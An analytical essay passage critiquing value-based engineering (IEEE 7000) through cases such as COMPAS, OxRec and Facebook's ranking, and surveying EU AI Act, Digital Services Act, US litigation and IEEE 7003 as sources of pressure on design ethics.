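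The best reply to this objection is to look for warnings that people gave in advance, since hindsight can't explain those. Friedman and Nissenbaum published their classification of bias in 1996, two years before Northpointe developed COMPAS. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned in 2014 that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts, two years before ProPublica's report. The FTC's case about friends' data predates Kogan's app. According to Reuters, researchers and activists had been warning Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar for years before the army's attacks of 2017.

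The record is less clear for engagement ranking. In her article for Social Europe, Spiekermann herself calls the hate, envy and addiction that spread through social networks "unforeseen". If she is right, that is a reason to look harder for such harms, but it isn't evidence that looking would have revealed them. Facebook asked tens of thousands of people what they valued before it set its ranking weights, and still missed the effect on publishers and political parties.

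The early warnings also create a problem for the third premise. The company didn't need a structured search to discover harms that people had already pointed out, and there is little evidence that a search would have found harms that nobody had pointed out. VBE seems most useful between these extremes, when a harm would have been easy to see if anyone had asked. OxRec's neighbourhood score is an example. A law professor saw the problem from outside in 2020, and a client from a poor district could have raised it in 2017.

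Advocates can also answer that a search is useful even when a complaint is already known, because it enters the complaint in the value register with a requirement and a manager's signature. Anyone who then ignores the complaint has visibly decided to do so. This is a good answer, but it supports keeping careful records more than asking three philosophical questions.

Coding errors such as OxRec's swapped formulas are a poor argument for value-based engineering. Ordinary software testing already calls for a test that would have exposed the swap. Value-based engineering could lead to the same test by deriving a requirement for accuracy from the value of fairness, but that would take much more work.

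### Whose values count

Even a successful search produces only a list of things people care about. In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that VSD had no sound way to get from such a list to a justified design. It didn't explain how to identify everyone with a stake or make clear what a value is. It also risked the "naturalistic fallacy", which here means concluding that something is good because people happen to value it. A survey could show that most residents of a county want harsh bail decisions, but it couldn't establish that such decisions are right. Manders-Huits also objected that VSD had no ethical theory to justify preferring one value to another.

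In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, published online in 2018, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued that designers who don't commit to an ethical theory can't distinguish genuine moral values from stakeholders' preferences, and may end up with an arbitrary or endless set of values. They recommended adding a "mid-level" theory, more specific than a general account of right and wrong but broad enough to cover many cases.

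VSD's founders have a partial answer, because their method includes philosophical work on values as well as surveys, and they supply a list of morally important values, such as privacy and autonomy. Friedman and David Hendry, quoted by Simon and colleagues, define human values as what is important to people, "with a focus on ethics and morality". This definition excludes mere preferences, such as a liking for green buttons. It doesn't settle which group is right when two groups both make moral claims, but leaving the choice of theory open lets people from different moral traditions use the method.

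VBE answers the critics more directly by naming its three ethical theories, but these can disagree. A utilitarian might accept detaining some harmless defendants to prevent violent crimes, while a follower of Kant might say that this uses those defendants as mere tools. Such disagreement helps during the search for values because it brings up more of them, but when the values are ranked, it brings back the difficulty that Manders-Huits described.

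Scheler's theory is meant to provide a firmer basis. Spiekermann compares core values to Plato's eternal ideas, and says that even across cultures people seldom doubt what these values are good for. If values exist independently of opinion, the charge of naturalistic fallacy is much weaker. On this view, stakeholders' feelings are evidence of a value that already exists, rather than the source of that value, much as several people seeing a tree is evidence that the tree is there.

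Many philosophers doubt that objective values exist. J. L. Mackie gave two well-known reasons in 1977. Moral codes differ between societies, and the differences seem to reflect ways of life rather than better or worse perception of the same values. Objective values would also be unlike anything else in the world, and people would need a special faculty to perceive them.

A defender of Scheler can reply that people disagree about plenty of objective matters, and that broad values such as security and friendship vary less between societies than particular rules do. That seems fair, but it helps least with weighing values against each other, which is where engineers most need help. Agreeing that liberty and public safety are both good doesn't determine how many harmless people a court may detain to prevent one assault. Scheler's ranking of values is supposed to guide such choices, but the ranking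 is much more contestable than the claim that liberty and safety are both good.

If no independent order of values settles the ranking, its authority has to come from who took part and on what terms. The conditions that VBE borrows from Habermas, such as equal standing and freedom to question any claim, then matter more than Scheler's metaphysics. Leaving defendants out of the discussion would undermine the ranking itself as well as leave a gap in the data.

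Discussion cannot remove the conflict between measures of fairness that Chouldechova proved. At most, advocates can argue that VBE would make a county choose a measure openly before anyone went to jail, instead of learning from journalists years later that there had been a choice. That would be an improvement, but any county could achieve it without VBE by requiring a written statement of its fairness measure and the reasons for it.

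### When the harm is profitable

The fourth premise is the weakest. A company can follow IEEE 7000 voluntarily, discover that its product harms people, record this and carry on. Spiekermann concedes much of this. In her telemedicine study, the chief executive was "not enthusiastic" about facing the platform's possible harms, let alone spending money to avoid them. Spiekermann adds that some investors dislike paying for an intangible good, and that nobody can measure ethical success precisely, partly because nobody can observe a security breach that never happened. A manager who spends money on prevention may therefore be unable to show that it worked.

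Spiekermann replies in Social Europe that regulation from above is "only half the story", because laws don't create a culture in which companies want to build good things. She thinks that to create that culture, industry needs trained Value Leads who can tell human value from monetary gain, and entrepreneurs who will forgo a risky investment. This is plausible for firms whose founders already care, and there may be many such firms. But it doesn't answer the objection about firms that profit from the harm, because the standard gives a Value Lead no power to overrule an executive.

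A simple model illustrates how much the fourth premise matters. Let *f* be the chance that a search reveals a particular harm, and *a* the chance that the company then acts on it successfully. Let *L* be the damage people would otherwise suffer before a repair, *R* the extra cost of repairing the system instead of building it differently, and *C* the cost of the search. For that one harm, the search is worth its cost if

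$$f \times a \times (L+R) > C$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a search has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a harm, and the company has only a 10 per cent chance of acting on what it finds. The search is then worth its cost only if the avoidable loss is more than 20 times that cost. If a law raised the chance of action to 80 per cent, the loss would only have to be more than two and a half times the cost. A real search looks for many harms at once, so it may pay for itself more easily, but a company that ignores the results still wastes most of the money.

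The same model helps with the fifth premise, because *L* depends on how long a harm goes unnoticed and whether anyone can undo it. Facebook could not recall the profiles that developers had copied, so early action was clearly better in that case. A court can't give back time spent in jail either, though nobody knows how many months of jail COMPAS's errors caused. A company can change a feed's weights in a day, which makes repair more attractive, even if users keep following the accounts they found through the old ranking.

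David Collingridge described a general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't predict its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of VBE concentrate on the first half of this dilemma and advocates of repair on the second. A limited trial can reveal some effects while the technology is still easy to change. In Amsterdam, only a pilot exposed how Smart Check treated real applicants. VBE leaves room for such trials, but its slogan-like contrast between ethics built in and ethics added afterwards makes them easy to forget.

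Some critics instead conclude from the court case that nobody should build the tool. Simon and colleagues end their article by saying that not every decision should be made by algorithms. VBE also allows an organisation to decide not to build, but one that starts the process has usually already decided that it wants a system, and the people running the process may depend on the project for work. Refusing to build, however, leaves decisions with officials whose biases may be worse and harder to measure. Simon and colleagues accept that a well-designed system could expose and reduce human biases. The choice not to build therefore needs the same evidence as the choice to build, including a comparison with the officials who would otherwise decide.

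### European rules for risk tools

Legal duties can supply the pressure that a voluntary process lacks. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, and eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. One ban covers predictions that an individual will commit a crime.

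This ban doesn't outlaw COMPAS, because it covers predictions based solely on profiling or on personality traits. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance, tools for probation officers and prisons fall outside the ban because a conviction, or detention on suspicion of a crime, is a verifiable fact that links the person to criminal activity. The guidance's examples of permitted inputs include socio-economic data. It classes these tools as high-risk, along with tools that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

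High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, check the data, keep records and provide human oversight. These duties overlap considerably with VBE's threats, controls and register, though the Act doesn't require anyone to search for values or rank them.

A few weeks before the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for risk tools and most other uses on the high-risk list, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in service by that date are exempt unless their design is significantly changed afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the Dutch probation service brings OxRec back and doesn't significantly redesign it after 2 December 2027, it could have until 2030 to comply, twelve years after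 adopting the tool. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and have mostly given Brussels more time.

One amendment could make it easier to test a tool such as OxRec for ethnic bias. It now allows both developers and users of high-risk systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require users such as the probation service to do this.

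OxRec may not be an AI system in the legal sense. The Dutch Inspectorate says it is, because its developers used a statistical procedure to learn the weights from labelled cases. It says Static-99R is not, because people devised that tool's rules. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find this distinction unconvincing, since both tools rest on statistical research. They argue that a broad definition would bring a lot of everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the AI Act, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's freedom. They expect the EU's Court of Justice to have to decide.

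VBE has an advantage here because IEEE 7000 applies to a system whether or not anyone calls it AI. In Social Europe, Spiekermann asks why people discuss values such as transparency and fairness only for AI, or even only for high-risk AI, when every digital system needs them. The OxRec dispute supports this complaint. A defendant has the same interest in a correct score whether a neural network produces it or an officer adds it up by hand on a form, but the Act probably wouldn't cover the form.

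### Rules for platforms

The AI Act bans only some kinds of manipulation. According to the wording in Mishcon's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A regulator would have to prove every element to use the ban against an engagement-ranked feed. The experiment on X found that the ranked feed changed some users' opinions, but it did not establish deception, intent or significant harm.

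Another provision, in the list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as those for organising a campaign. A chatbot that argues for a candidate would be covered. Cambridge Analytica's personality scores are harder to classify, because voters saw the advertisements but not the scores, although choosing whom to persuade goes beyond organising a campaign. An ordinary feed probably wouldn't be covered, since the company intends it to hold attention, even if it has other effects.

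The Digital Services Act fits the network cases better. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their design and ranking systems could harm elections, public debate, fundamental rights and children. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks, submit to an independent audit and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In effect, the law requires platforms to search for some of the values at stake and penalises them for ignoring what they find.

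One early case suggests that this can work quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened proceedings, TikTok suspended the programme within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. Other cases have moved more slowly. The Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024, eleven days after Romania's court annulled the presidential vote. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency about advertisements and data for researchers, not ranking. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the rules on addictive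 design.

Platforms also write their own risk assessments, so they can play down harms they profit from. The auditors and the Commission can challenge an assessment, which makes this harder than under a voluntary standard, but both depend heavily on information from the platforms.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A lawsuit has also put pressure on design in the United States. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

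The woman's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay because a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post. After hearing five weeks of evidence, the jury concluded that design, as distinct from content, had contributed to the harm, which makes the verdict unusually relevant to the second premise. But the jury decided only one person's case, and that case concerned addiction and mental health rather than political manipulation, so the verdict doesn't supply the missing evidence about votes.

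The verdict also isn't final, since both companies appealed in July after the judge refused a new trial in June. Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. If it survives appeal, it would strengthen the fourth premise by giving managers a financial reason to act on warnings about design. It could also discourage them from writing such warnings down, because a value register listing a harm the company then ignored would be valuable evidence for plaintiffs.

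### Where the standards fit

Companies could use IEEE 7000 to carry out assessments that these laws require, particularly the parts about finding affected groups and tracing controls back to the concerns behind them, but this would not prove that they had complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, in its October 2026 update, explains that only harmonised European standards create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

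IEEE also has a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003, published in January 2025. An organisation following it keeps a "bias profile", a record of the choices and checks it makes about bias throughout a system's life. The organisation identifies the people the system could affect, examines how well the data represent them, and watches for drift, meaning changes in the data or the setting that make an old model unreliable. IEEE 7003 fits COMPAS and OxRec more closely than IEEE 7000 does. A team could use IEEE 7000 to decide whether to build a risk tool and what fairness should mean for it, and IEEE 7003 to check the formula. IEEE 7003 is much less useful for a feed that makes people angrier without treating any group unfairly.

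Neither standard is binding by itself, but public agencies don't have to wait until 2027 or 2030 to make one binding. A court or probation service that buys a risk tool can require either standard in the contract, along with a right to inspect the weights, and reject a supplier who refuses.
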